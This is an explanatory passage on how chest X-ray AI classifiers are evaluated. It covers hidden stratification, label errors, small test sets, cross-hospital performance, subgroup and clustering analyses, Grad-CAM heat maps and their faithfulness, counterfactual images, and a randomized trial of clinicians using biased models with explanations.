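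Even a model that receives only the image may infer some of this background from it. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) used notes from earlier hospital stays to predict the findings on later radiographs, and the notes were often enough without the image. The paper then tested ordinary image classifiers on pairs of patients with similar predicted risks, where only one patient in each pair had the finding. The classifiers did substantially worse on these pairs than on the full test set.

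They also reweighted the test data to remove the link between the notes and the finding. Each case received the weight

w = P(label) / P(label | earlier notes)

If 10% of all patients have edema but a patient's notes suggest a 40% risk, that patient counts as 0.25 of a case if edema is present (0.1/0.4) and as 1.5 cases if it is absent (0.9/0.6). Performance also fell here, but by less. The classifiers may have been inferring patients' backgrounds from the images, but Wang and colleagues point out that high-risk patients with and without a finding may also be harder to tell apart.

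To test a model directly on the cause of edema, researchers could give it the same radiograph with notes that suggest heart failure and then with notes that suggest sepsis, and could also keep the notes fixed while changing the radiograph. They would record the probability the model gives each cause as well as its final answer. The reference standard would have to come from evidence the model did not receive, such as the protein content of the edema fluid. If doctors had worked out the cause from the same notes, a model could match their answer using the notes alone.

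## Why average test scores hide failures, and tests that expose them

The ChestX-ray14 network that often missed untreated pneumothoraces still had a respectable overall AUROC of 0.87. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several kinds of case. If nobody has recorded which kind each case is, a good score on the common kinds can hide a bad score on a rare or dangerous one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification.

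### How a good average conceals a bad subgroup

Suppose a test set contains 60 pneumothoraces with a drain, 40 without one and 1,000 healthy patients. The drained cases form 60,000 pairs with the healthy patients, and at an AUROC of 0.94 the network ranks 56,400 of those pairs correctly. The undrained cases form 40,000 pairs, and at an AUROC of 0.77 it ranks 30,800 correctly. That makes 87,200 correct pairs out of 100,000. The number of healthy patients cancels out, leaving an average weighted by each subgroup's share of the diseased cases:

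0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.87

The two subgroup AUROCs are the measured ones, and the 60% share is an assumption chosen to match the overall score. If the share changes and the network stays the same, the overall score still moves:

| Share of pneumothoraces with a drain | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.91 |
| 95% | 0.93 |

A developer could raise the score from 0.87 to 0.91 by adding follow-up images of treated patients to the test set, without making the network any better at finding untreated pneumothoraces.

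The formula applies only if the subgroups share the same healthy patients. If each subgroup has its own healthy patients, the overall AUROC can be higher than the AUROC within any one subgroup, as it was when Zech and colleagues pooled images from two hospitals.

Sensitivity is also a weighted average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist record the type of each fracture in the test set of a hip-fracture network with an AUROC of 0.994. The network found 98.1% of all 643 fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which are breaks through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total but about 7 of the roughly 12 fractures the network missed.

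### Test sets with the same faults as the training data

Developers often set aside a random part of a dataset for testing, and that part tends to have the same correlations as the rest. If drains often appear with pneumothorax in the training images, they will in the test images too, so a network that detects drains will do well on both.

The test labels often come from the same software as the training labels. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report that the software labeled as pneumonia even though it ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". If 10 of 100 test images had a mistake like this, a network that was right about every patient would score 90%, while one that reproduced every label would score 100%. A network can't reproduce purely random mistakes, but it can learn mistakes that correlate with something visible. For example, doctors may ask about pneumonia more often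 in patients who look sick, which makes those patients' reports more likely to mention it.

Some labels are also less accurate for one subgroup than for another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a set of limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". The label was "abnormal" for 92% of the images with fractures, but for only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. A network trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease.

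A label can also leave out the distinction that matters, as CheXpert's edema label does with the cause.

Radiologists can audit the labels, as two did for Rafferty and Rajan. They accepted 75% to 85% of the "no finding" labels but only 15% to 40% of the lung cancer labels. On both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the original reports supported the radiologists in most disputed cases.

The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on 47 of the 240 images. In 40 of these, one accepted the label and the other saw no abnormality or couldn't make out the finding. Some apparent label errors may therefore be findings that are hard to see. Because the audit selected images by label, it mostly caught labels for diseases the patient did not have. It could detect a completely missed disease only among the 20 "no finding" images from each dataset.

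### Twenty cases are too few

Even with perfect labels, a test set may contain too few edge cases to measure. If a model gets a share p of n cases right, the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 16 out of 20 cases right, the simple 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 80% plus or minus 18 percentage points. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives 58% to 92%. The model could be nearly as good as it is on ordinary cases, or only slightly better than a coin toss. Even getting all 20 right would not be conclusive, since a model that fails on 14% of such cases has about a 5% chance of doing so.

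With 320 cases, the interval around 80% narrows to 75–84%. But if only one patient in 200 has the edge case, a hospital would have to search about 64,000 radiographs to find 320.

Testing many small subgroups creates the opposite problem, because one of them is likely to look bad by chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 20 subgroups, and each subgroup has 20 patients. The chance that the model scores 65% or less in at least one subgroup is about 84%.

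### Images from somewhere else

A shortcut that works in one hospital may not work in another, so the simplest way to look for one is to test the model on outside images. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four datasets and tested them on all four. They used only PA images, so a different mix of bedside and standing patients can't explain the results. The AUROCs for one design, DenseNet161, averaged over six labels, were:

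| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.85** | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 | **0.88** | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.52 | 0.65 | **0.92** | 0.72 |
| PadChest | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The network trained on MIMIC-CXR was no better than guessing on any of the other three. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, also trained a DenseNet on CheXpert, but its AUROCs on the same three outside datasets ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. They tested different findings and used more training images, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that how researchers select and process the images can greatly affect the scores.

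Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance depends more on the pair of datasets than on the network's design. Their PadChest results don't fit this well, since the AUROC on PadChest for networks trained on CheXpert ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 depending on the design. The small number of pneumothoraces may be part of the reason. Their PadChest selection contained only 48, and a tenth of the images went into the test set, so the pneumothorax score, which made up a sixth of the average, depended on about five images with the condition.

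*Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* describes a smaller drop. A network trained to distinguish drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis had an AUROC of 0.79 in cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, but only 0.65 on images from a country left out of training. The same network design could also learn to identify the country an image came from.

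Rafferty and Rajan ran a similar check by training a network to identify which dataset an image came from, using only its pixels. It correctly identified 90% of the CheXpert images and at least 99.9% of those from each of the other datasets, compared with 25% expected from guessing. If datasets with different disease rates are pooled, a model could learn to use an image's source to predict disease. This result doesn't show that a particular disease model uses the same cues. A model trained only on CheXpert gains nothing in training from recognizing CheXpert images, because all its training images come from that dataset.

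### Scores for each subgroup

If a dataset records patients' characteristics, researchers can calculate a separate score for each group. Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *The Subgroup Imperative*, looked for gaps in performance between patient groups, care settings and diseases. Rafferty and Rajan compared scores by age and sex. Their CheXpert network had an overall AUROC of 0.85, but it scored 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64 and only 0.60, close to guessing, for those under 40.

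They attribute such gaps to how common each group is in the training data. That fits the results for the youngest patients, who were a minority in all three datasets with recorded ages. It doesn't explain why the network's AUROC in PadChest was 0.82 for older patients, who made up 63% of the images, but 0.97 for the 40 to 64 group. The network also did worse on women than on men in PadChest, even though women were a slight majority.

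Subgroup scores can also show the effect of changing a model. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared an ordinary CheXpert model with classifiers built on a foundation model, a large network trained for general use. It scored them by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The foundation-model classifiers scored 6.8% to 7.8% below their average for women on "no finding", and 10.7% to 11.6% below it for Black patients on pleural effusion. Their gaps between groups were substantially larger than the ordinary model's.

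A subgroup test can also show that a model lacks a suspected weakness. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial pneumothorax detector on 2,557 studies. Its developers had trained it to recognize 124 findings, including chest drains. The AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain, so the detector could find untreated pneumothoraces. But like the MedCLIP test, this one compared undrained patients only with one another, so it can't rule out false alarms caused by drains.

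The largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who were not upright. Position was the only tested characteristic that the developers had not included among the 124 findings. Seah and colleagues take this as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient lies flat. The vendor, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

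Hospitals often lack the records for such comparisons. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore train networks to predict characteristics such as age group and sex from the image. They use a small set of patients with real records to correct the predictions, then score the disease model in each predicted group.

They also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where a model does worst. For pleural effusion in CheXpert, they tested five existing methods for making models more reliable across subgroups. Worst-group accuracy was still 12 to 20 percentage points below average accuracy, which weighted patients with and without an effusion equally. Adding the predicted groups to training raised worst-group accuracy for four of the methods but lowered it for the best one, from 78% to 75%. The approach can reveal failures only in subgroups defined by characteristics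 that someone has chosen to predict.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried to predict individual errors by ten leading CheXpert models on 700 studies that radiologists had labeled. They checked which patient characteristics were associated with mistakes on five findings. Age was statistically significant in 24 of the 50 combinations of model and finding, when chance alone would produce two or three. Having a side view was significant in only two, both for edema, which could easily be chance.

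They then trained a second program to estimate how likely each answer was to be wrong. The AUROC here is the chance that it considers a random wrong answer more suspicious than a random right one:

| Information used | Average AUROC for predicting errors |
|---|---|
| Patient's age and sex, and the views taken | 0.60 |
| Distance between the model's score and its threshold | 0.75 |
| The model's score, with age, sex and views | 0.88 |

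For edema, the best version reached 0.92. It probably beat the simple distance because errors are more common on one side of the threshold than the other. If a finding is rare, for instance, a model's positive answers may be wrong much more often than its negative ones.

Chen and colleagues also tried reversing the answers most likely to be wrong, but this raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.008 for any finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the program flags 80 of those and 15% of the 900 correct ones. Reversing all 215 flagged answers would fix 80 and spoil 135. Sending them to a radiologist makes more sense, because the radiologist would see 80% of the errors by checking about a fifth of the answers.

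The method is least useful for confident mistakes. If a skin fold and a real pneumothorax both score 0.95 in patients of the same age and sex with the same X-ray views, the program has no information to separate them. Chen and colleagues had access only to the models' outputs and acknowledge that they couldn't investigate why the models failed.

### Letting a program form the groups

Researchers can also search for high-error subgroups without naming them first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a method called k-means to group pneumothorax images for which the ChestX-ray14 network calculated similar numbers just before its final score. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. A radiologist looking through the two groups would probably have noticed the difference.

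This method requires access to the network's internal numbers, but you don't need to know what they mean. It doesn't always work. On the limb X-rays, metal hardware was about equally common in the high-error and low-error groups (29% and 26%), even though the network performed much better on images with hardware than on the rest.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, needed only the outputs of the model being tested. They described each image using the original version of CLIP, which was trained on ordinary pictures and captions, then sorted the images into 15 groups using both this description and the model's predictions. They first tested the method on a failure they had created by adding a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays so that both were correlated with the disease label. Comparing the model's performance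 only on images with and without the lines missed the larger gap caused by the tags, but the automatic groups captured it without any information about the tags or lines.

They then ran a model that detected enlarged hearts on 22,281 unaltered test images from CheXpert Plus, an expanded version of CheXpert. Accuracy was around 90% in most of the groups and below 60% in the worst. Grouping the images by any one of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other findings, did not produce a group with accuracy that low.

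The method itself may cause part of this contrast. It groups images partly by the model's predictions, so it can collect the ones the model was unsure about, where accuracy will be low. The groups also did not closely match any recorded attribute, so Bissoto and colleagues could show that the model did badly on certain images but not what those images had in common.

Groups this large can still hide errors on rare mimics. Fifteen equal groups would hold about 1,485 images each. If one group included 50 images with skin folds and a pneumothorax model got all 50 wrong, the group's accuracy would fall by only about 3 percentage points.

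### Grouping images by fine and coarse detail

Halimi and colleagues group images without using the model. They start with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry edges, fine texture and noise. The transform gives the strength S of each wave, and they arrange these strengths on a grid where distance from the center corresponds to frequency.

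They then average the strengths around each ring of the grid:

P(r) = average of S over all waves at distance r from the center

This reduces the image to a short profile of how much coarse and fine detail it contains. It discards the direction of that detail, so rotating the image hardly changes the profile.

The distance between two images is 1 minus the correlation between their profiles. The distance between (8, 4, 2) and (16, 8, 4) is 0, because the second profile has the same shape at twice the strength. The distance between (8, 4, 2) and (8, 3, 3) is about 0.05, because the balance of coarse and fine detail differs. A change in overall contrast therefore doesn't affect the distance, but a change in sharpness or noise can.

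Next, a clustering program starts with every image as its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until the distance between them reaches the median distance between pairs of images. Halimi and colleagues pool all groups with fewer than 10 images into one outlier group. They don't use the disease labels or the model's scores until they calculate an AUROC for each group.

They tried the method on a network trained to detect three findings in CheXpert. In an initial check with a simpler clustering program, the AUROC varied more between spectral groups than between random groups with the same sizes and disease rates, in some cases nearly twice as much. The results for the outlier groups on outside data were:

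| Finding | Dataset | All test images | Outlier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | PadChest | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| | MIMIC-CXR | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| | ChestX-ray14 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Atelectasis | PadChest | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| | MIMIC-CXR | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| | ChestX-ray14 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion | PadChest | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| | ChestX-ray14 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The network did worse on the outliers in seven of the nine tests and better in two, both on PadChest. On new CheXpert images, it did about as well on the outlier group as on the others. So an unusual profile is a reason to check an image, but it doesn't reliably predict failure.

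For effusion in ChestX-ray14, splitting the patients by age, sex or projection gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.86, so none of these splits revealed a group as bad as the one in the table with an AUROC of 0.65. But Halimi and colleagues don't state how many images the outlier groups contained, and they give no confidence intervals. If a group had 20 patients with the disease and 20 without, the interval around an AUROC of 0.80 would run from about 0.66 to 0.94. With groups that small, several of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

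All three researchers work at AZmed, a company that sells software for reading X-rays, so the method still needs independent testing. The method is best suited to failures caused by the machine or the image processing, because these affect the whole image. A skin fold changes only a small part of the image, so it would probably have little effect on the profile.

### Finding the reason for a failure

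If a hospital finds that its model misses far more pneumonia in patients under 40 than in older ones, the subgroup score alone can't show which of three causes is responsible. The labels for younger patients may be worse, in which case a radiologist should correct them before anyone blames the model. The model may be using signs of age as evidence of pneumonia, and training it on data without the link between age and pneumonia might help. Or pneumonia may be fainter in the young patients who came to this hospital, in which case neither remedy would work.

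Further experiments can narrow down the reason for a performance gap between patient groups without looking inside the model. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes one that swapped the training data. Sensitivity and false-alarm rates differed between patient groups, both for models trained on CheXpert and for those trained on MIMIC-CXR. When the researchers tested each model on the other dataset, the gaps in each test set stayed largely the same. This suggests that the gaps came from the mix of patients in the test sets and not from something the models had learned.

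Researchers can also change one feature of an image and see whether the score changes. This can confirm a shortcut, but someone has to suspect the feature first. DeGrave and colleagues tested left-right markers this way after noticing them in heat maps.

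## What heat maps show, and whether they help clinicians catch errors

Sjoding and colleagues used heat maps to examine mistakes they had already found. Developers also display a heat map beside each answer, hoping a doctor will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. This harder task works only if the map reflects what the network used and wrong answers come with maps that a doctor would find odd.

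### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the standard heat-map methods for chest radiographs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it to produce a coarse map of the image regions that matter for a prediction. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied it to a DenseNet121 that read images of 320 by 320 pixels. The network's last convolutional layer represents each image as a grid of 10 by 10 squares, so on a detector 43 cm wide, each square is about 4 cm across.

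To explain the score for a finding, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score z would rise if feature k became slightly stronger in square i. It averages this over all N squares to get a weight for the feature:

α_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∂z/∂A_k(i)

A_k(i) is the strength of feature k in square i, and z is the score before the network converts it to a number between 0 and 1. In each square, Grad-CAM then multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

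L(i) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i))

Software enlarges the grid to the size of the radiograph and colors it, often with red for the highest values.

The addition in the second formula is where the map loses information. Suppose a network has only three features, with weights of 2, 1 and −1 for "enlarged heart". Feature 1 responds to a wide heart and feature 2 to pacemaker wires. With invented values:

| Square | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Value on the map |
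|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the heart, patient A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Over the heart, patient B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lung base, patient A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 (total of −1) |

The heat map shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not which feature in that area mattered. Both patients get the same red patch over the heart, although the model relied on the size of the heart in patient A and on the pacemaker wires in patient B.

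In a DenseNet, the totals for all the squares add up to the score minus a constant before Grad-CAM removes the negative totals. The map therefore shows how the evidence is spread over the image, but it isn't an independent check on the answer. Removing the negative totals hides evidence against the finding. If a cue covers the whole image, such as the way a hospital processes its radiographs, the map has no particular place to highlight.

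### Do heat maps land on the disease?

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven kinds of heat map with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on the CheXpert test set. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, as a human benchmark. They already knew which findings were present, so they only had to locate them.

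Grad-CAM on a DenseNet did best overall, but on average its overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the radiologists', and its brightest point was 29% less likely to fall inside the reference outline. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation and atelectasis it was higher.

The result for support devices is the most relevant to shortcuts, because this category included chest drains and pacemakers. The network detected devices with an AUROC of 0.97, but the brightest point of the map fell on a device only 36% of the time. A doctor therefore can't rule out that a network used a chest drain just because the map doesn't highlight it. Saporta and colleagues point out that poor localization could come from either the map or the network. For example, the network may have detected devices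 indirectly, using other signs that the image was taken at the bedside.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because many diseases usually appear in the same place. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight kinds of heat map with a single template that averaged the disease outlines in the training data. Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the template for pneumothorax, and only XRAI beat it for pneumonia. Networks trained on outlines or boxes drawn around the disease did better than all the heat maps.

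Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested the effect of position more directly by converting each heat map into a box and comparing it with control boxes of the same size, placed at the center of the image, at random or at a shifted position. Grad-CAM and the related class activation mapping beat the best of these controls on two to four of seven findings in ChestX-ray14, and on two of eight in the collection that Saporta and colleagues released. Radiologists beat the controls on four to seven findings. A fixed box located every enlarged heart, so a map that highlights the heart is weak evidence that the network measured its size.

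### Do heat maps describe the network?

A heat map could match a radiologist's outline perfectly and still misrepresent which parts of the image the network used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, states that a faithful explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

One way to test whether a heat map reflects what a network has learned is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones. The new network can't recognize disease, so its heat map should look very different. Arun and colleagues did this with networks for pneumothorax and pneumonia. A method passed if the maps before and after the change were less alike than the maps of two unrelated images. Grad-CAM passed for both diseases, but five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two failed for pneumonia. XRAI, which builds its maps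 from whole regions of the image, located both diseases best but failed the test for both. Some of its success may therefore have come from the image itself rather than from what the network had learned.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different random starts and compared the maps. They set a minimum similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Grad-CAM met for pneumonia but not for pneumothorax. The two networks may have learned to use different evidence, so this result isn't necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM. But after a hospital updated its software, doctors could see the highlighted area move even when the model's answer stayed the same.

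Newer studies hide parts of the image and check whether the answer changes. *Attention Without Grounding* describes a test that hides 256 patches, one at a time, to check whether the highlighted patches affect the answer most. It also includes two tests of location. Every vision-language model tested failed at least one of the three, but the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers used for comparison passed them all. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that existing attribution methods often miss the evidence behind vision-language models' answers. It proposes changing one anatomical region at a time and measuring the effect.

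Changing a heat map to locate abnormalities more accurately can make it less faithful to what the classifier used. Qiu multiplied a classifier's heat map by a second map, which showed how unusual each patch was compared with the same patch in 1,000 other radiographs. The combined map matched the radiologists' boxes better by a strict measure. But when Qiu hid parts of the image to test what the classifier had used, the combined map was the least faithful of the three methods tested. It partly showed where the image was abnormal, whether or not the classifier had used the abnormality.

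### Wrong answers with sensible maps

Even a faithful map may not reveal an error. Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on new patients from the same hospital, on CheXpert images from Stanford and on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each positive answer, they calculated how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest:

E = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

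If 90% of the heat falls in a region that covers 60% of the image, E is 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image would give an E of 1.

They then tested whether correct answers had a higher E than wrong ones, and compared this with a simpler signal, the distance between the network's score and its threshold. For the DenseNet, the results, with AUROCs for separating correct answers from wrong ones, were:

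| Hospital | Positive answers that were wrong | AUROC, heat map | AUROC, distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 64% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The heat map was useful only in Hanoi, and even there the distance from the threshold was better. Keeping only the half of Hanoi's positive answers farthest from the threshold would have lowered the share of wrong answers from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps would have lowered it only to 50%. At the training hospital, choosing by heat map was slightly worse than keeping every positive answer.

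Chapagai and colleagues also combined the signals in a program fitted at the training hospital. Including the heat map made the program perform worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. The overall conclusion was the same with a second network design and two other kinds of heat map.

This is because a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is usually in the chest, just as it is for a correct answer. A skin fold mistaken for a pneumothorax lies across the lung, so its map would look reasonable when judged by E. But E is crude because it records only that the heat was somewhere in the chest, while a radiologist might notice that it was on a chest drain. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps. Some of the apparent errors at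 the training hospital may also have been real findings missing from the labels.

Heat maps help even less with missed disease. At Stanford, the DenseNet detected only 0.8% of edema cases, compared with 42% at the training hospital. It still ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUROC of about 0.83, but the old threshold was far too high for the new images. Software that displays a heat map only for positive answers would have shown nothing for almost all of the patients with edema. The remedy is to reset the threshold using local images.

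### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Heat maps work best for someone who already suspects a particular cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training data so they would know what each network relied on. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images. They counted a network as faulty if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that class once the cue was added.

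When an image contained a tag, the faulty networks' heat maps usually highlighted it. They highlighted the blurred background much less reliably. The maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the network did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag wasn't proof of a shortcut. An investigator who looked only at images without the tag could miss the shortcut, because the maps had no tag to highlight.

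Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. For faulty classifiers, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heat map, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The maps apparently made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifiers. The median fell to 2 only when participants received both a warning and an explanation that tested named concepts, such as the planted cue.

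None of these experiments used chest radiographs or Grad-CAM, and the user study did not involve medical images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

Heat maps have helped expose shortcuts in chest X-ray networks, such as the reliance on left-right markers that Zech et al. and DeGrave et al. found. Both teams were studying the networks as a whole and could compare many images. An investigator who saw a corner marker highlighted in 60 of 200 maps would have good reason to test whether changing the marker changes the score, while a doctor who sees it highlighted on one radiograph may reasonably ignore it.

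A heat map that suggests the model relied on an artifact doesn't mean its answer is wrong. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified radiographs and found signs in 9% of them that the network was using artifacts. The review included only correct answers, so it can't show whether such maps are more common when the network is wrong.

Shortcuts are easier to spot when they appear by name in an explanation. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from patients' records and used a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Anyone who read that variable's name could understand the problem. With a heat map, a doctor has to work out what the highlighted area means.

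### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a radiograph could change so that the network would give a different answer. One way to make one is to search for a new image x′ that stays close to the original image x but gets a chosen score. The search minimizes

distance(x, x′) + λ × (target score − score of x′)²

where λ sets how much the score matters compared with staying close to the original. Suppose the network gives a radiograph a score of 0.2 for an enlarged heart, and the target is 0.8. If the new image has a wider heart, the network probably uses heart size. If it has a pacemaker instead, the network may be using pacemakers. Grad-CAM could highlight the same area in both cases, but the counterfactual image shows what changed there.

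A search that can change every pixel freely may produce only a faint speckle, because tiny changes to many pixels can greatly change a network's score. Researchers can avoid this by searching only among images that a generator, a network trained to produce realistic radiographs, can make. In a related approach, DeGrave and colleagues trained a network to make COVID-negative images resemble positive ones.

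Generators can introduce errors of their own. A generator learns which features often occur together, so it may add pacemaker wires whenever it enlarges a heart, even if the classifier doesn't use them. It may also blur the fine edge of a collapsed lung or add a texture that real radiographs don't have, and either change may affect the classifier's output. A generator trained only to make one collection of images resemble another can change anything that differs between the collections, including features that the classifier doesn't use.

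Researchers can check for these errors by making each change separately in the original radiograph. If adding the wires leaves the score at 0.2 and widening the heart raises it to 0.7, the wires were probably a by-product. They can also run the radiograph through the generator without requesting any edits. If the score changes anyway, the generator itself is affecting it.

### A trial with 457 clinicians

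The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues, who had earlier trained heart-failure networks on skewed data, tested whether this transparency protects patients from a biased model.

The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Two cases came without AI, three with scores from a standard model and three with scores from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received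 explanations with the scores and 231 did not.

Each participant saw one of three biases. Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registration, describes them:

| Diagnosis affected | When the biased model gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | Body mass index of 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | Age 80 or over |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the radiograph |

The explanations were Grad-CAM heat maps, which appeared over the radiograph when a score was above 50 out of 100. Some were fairly clear signs of a flawed model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map from the "pneumonia" model, which the researchers had trained to predict age. It highlights the collarbones, other chest bones and spine instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. One of the researchers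 told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heart failure maps highlighted body fat. The COPD bias would have been harder to recognize, because a filter affects the whole image.

Without AI, the clinicians' judgments were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
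|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' overall accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the standard model raised it, even though it was biased for only one of the three diagnoses. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the affected diagnosis would have fallen by about 34 points.

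With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model. With the standard model, heat maps appeared to add 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance.

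The clinicians did not know that some of the scores came from a biased model, just as a doctor in practice would not know about an undiscovered shortcut. They did have the patient's history and test results, which gave them grounds to overrule the model. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A highlighted collarbone helps only if the doctor realizes that the network may be using signs of age.

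The trial didn't specifically recruit radiologists, who might have recognized the problem more often. Radiologists at the South Korean hospital rejected all 195 false pneumothorax alarms in their official reports. The trial also tested only one kind of explanation, and it used written cases in which a wrong answer couldn't harm a patient. The models' biases were extreme, since a real model would be unlikely to give a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over.

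### When explanations help, and when a model should defer

Explanations helped radiologists in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Two groups looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs, one with an AI system that explained its answers and the other with one that did not. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the cases with disease, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Specificity, calculated from these figures, was about 77% with explanations and 68% without.

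The results may differ from those of Jabbour and colleagues because the tasks differed. If an explanation marks a possible lesion, a radiologist can check whether one is there. The clinicians in the Jabbour trial had to infer from highlighted bone or fat that the model was using the wrong kind of evidence. An average over 50 images also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so a higher average doesn't guarantee fewer errors of every kind. In the study covered by AuntMinnie, better rationales also led readers to accept more wrong suggestions.

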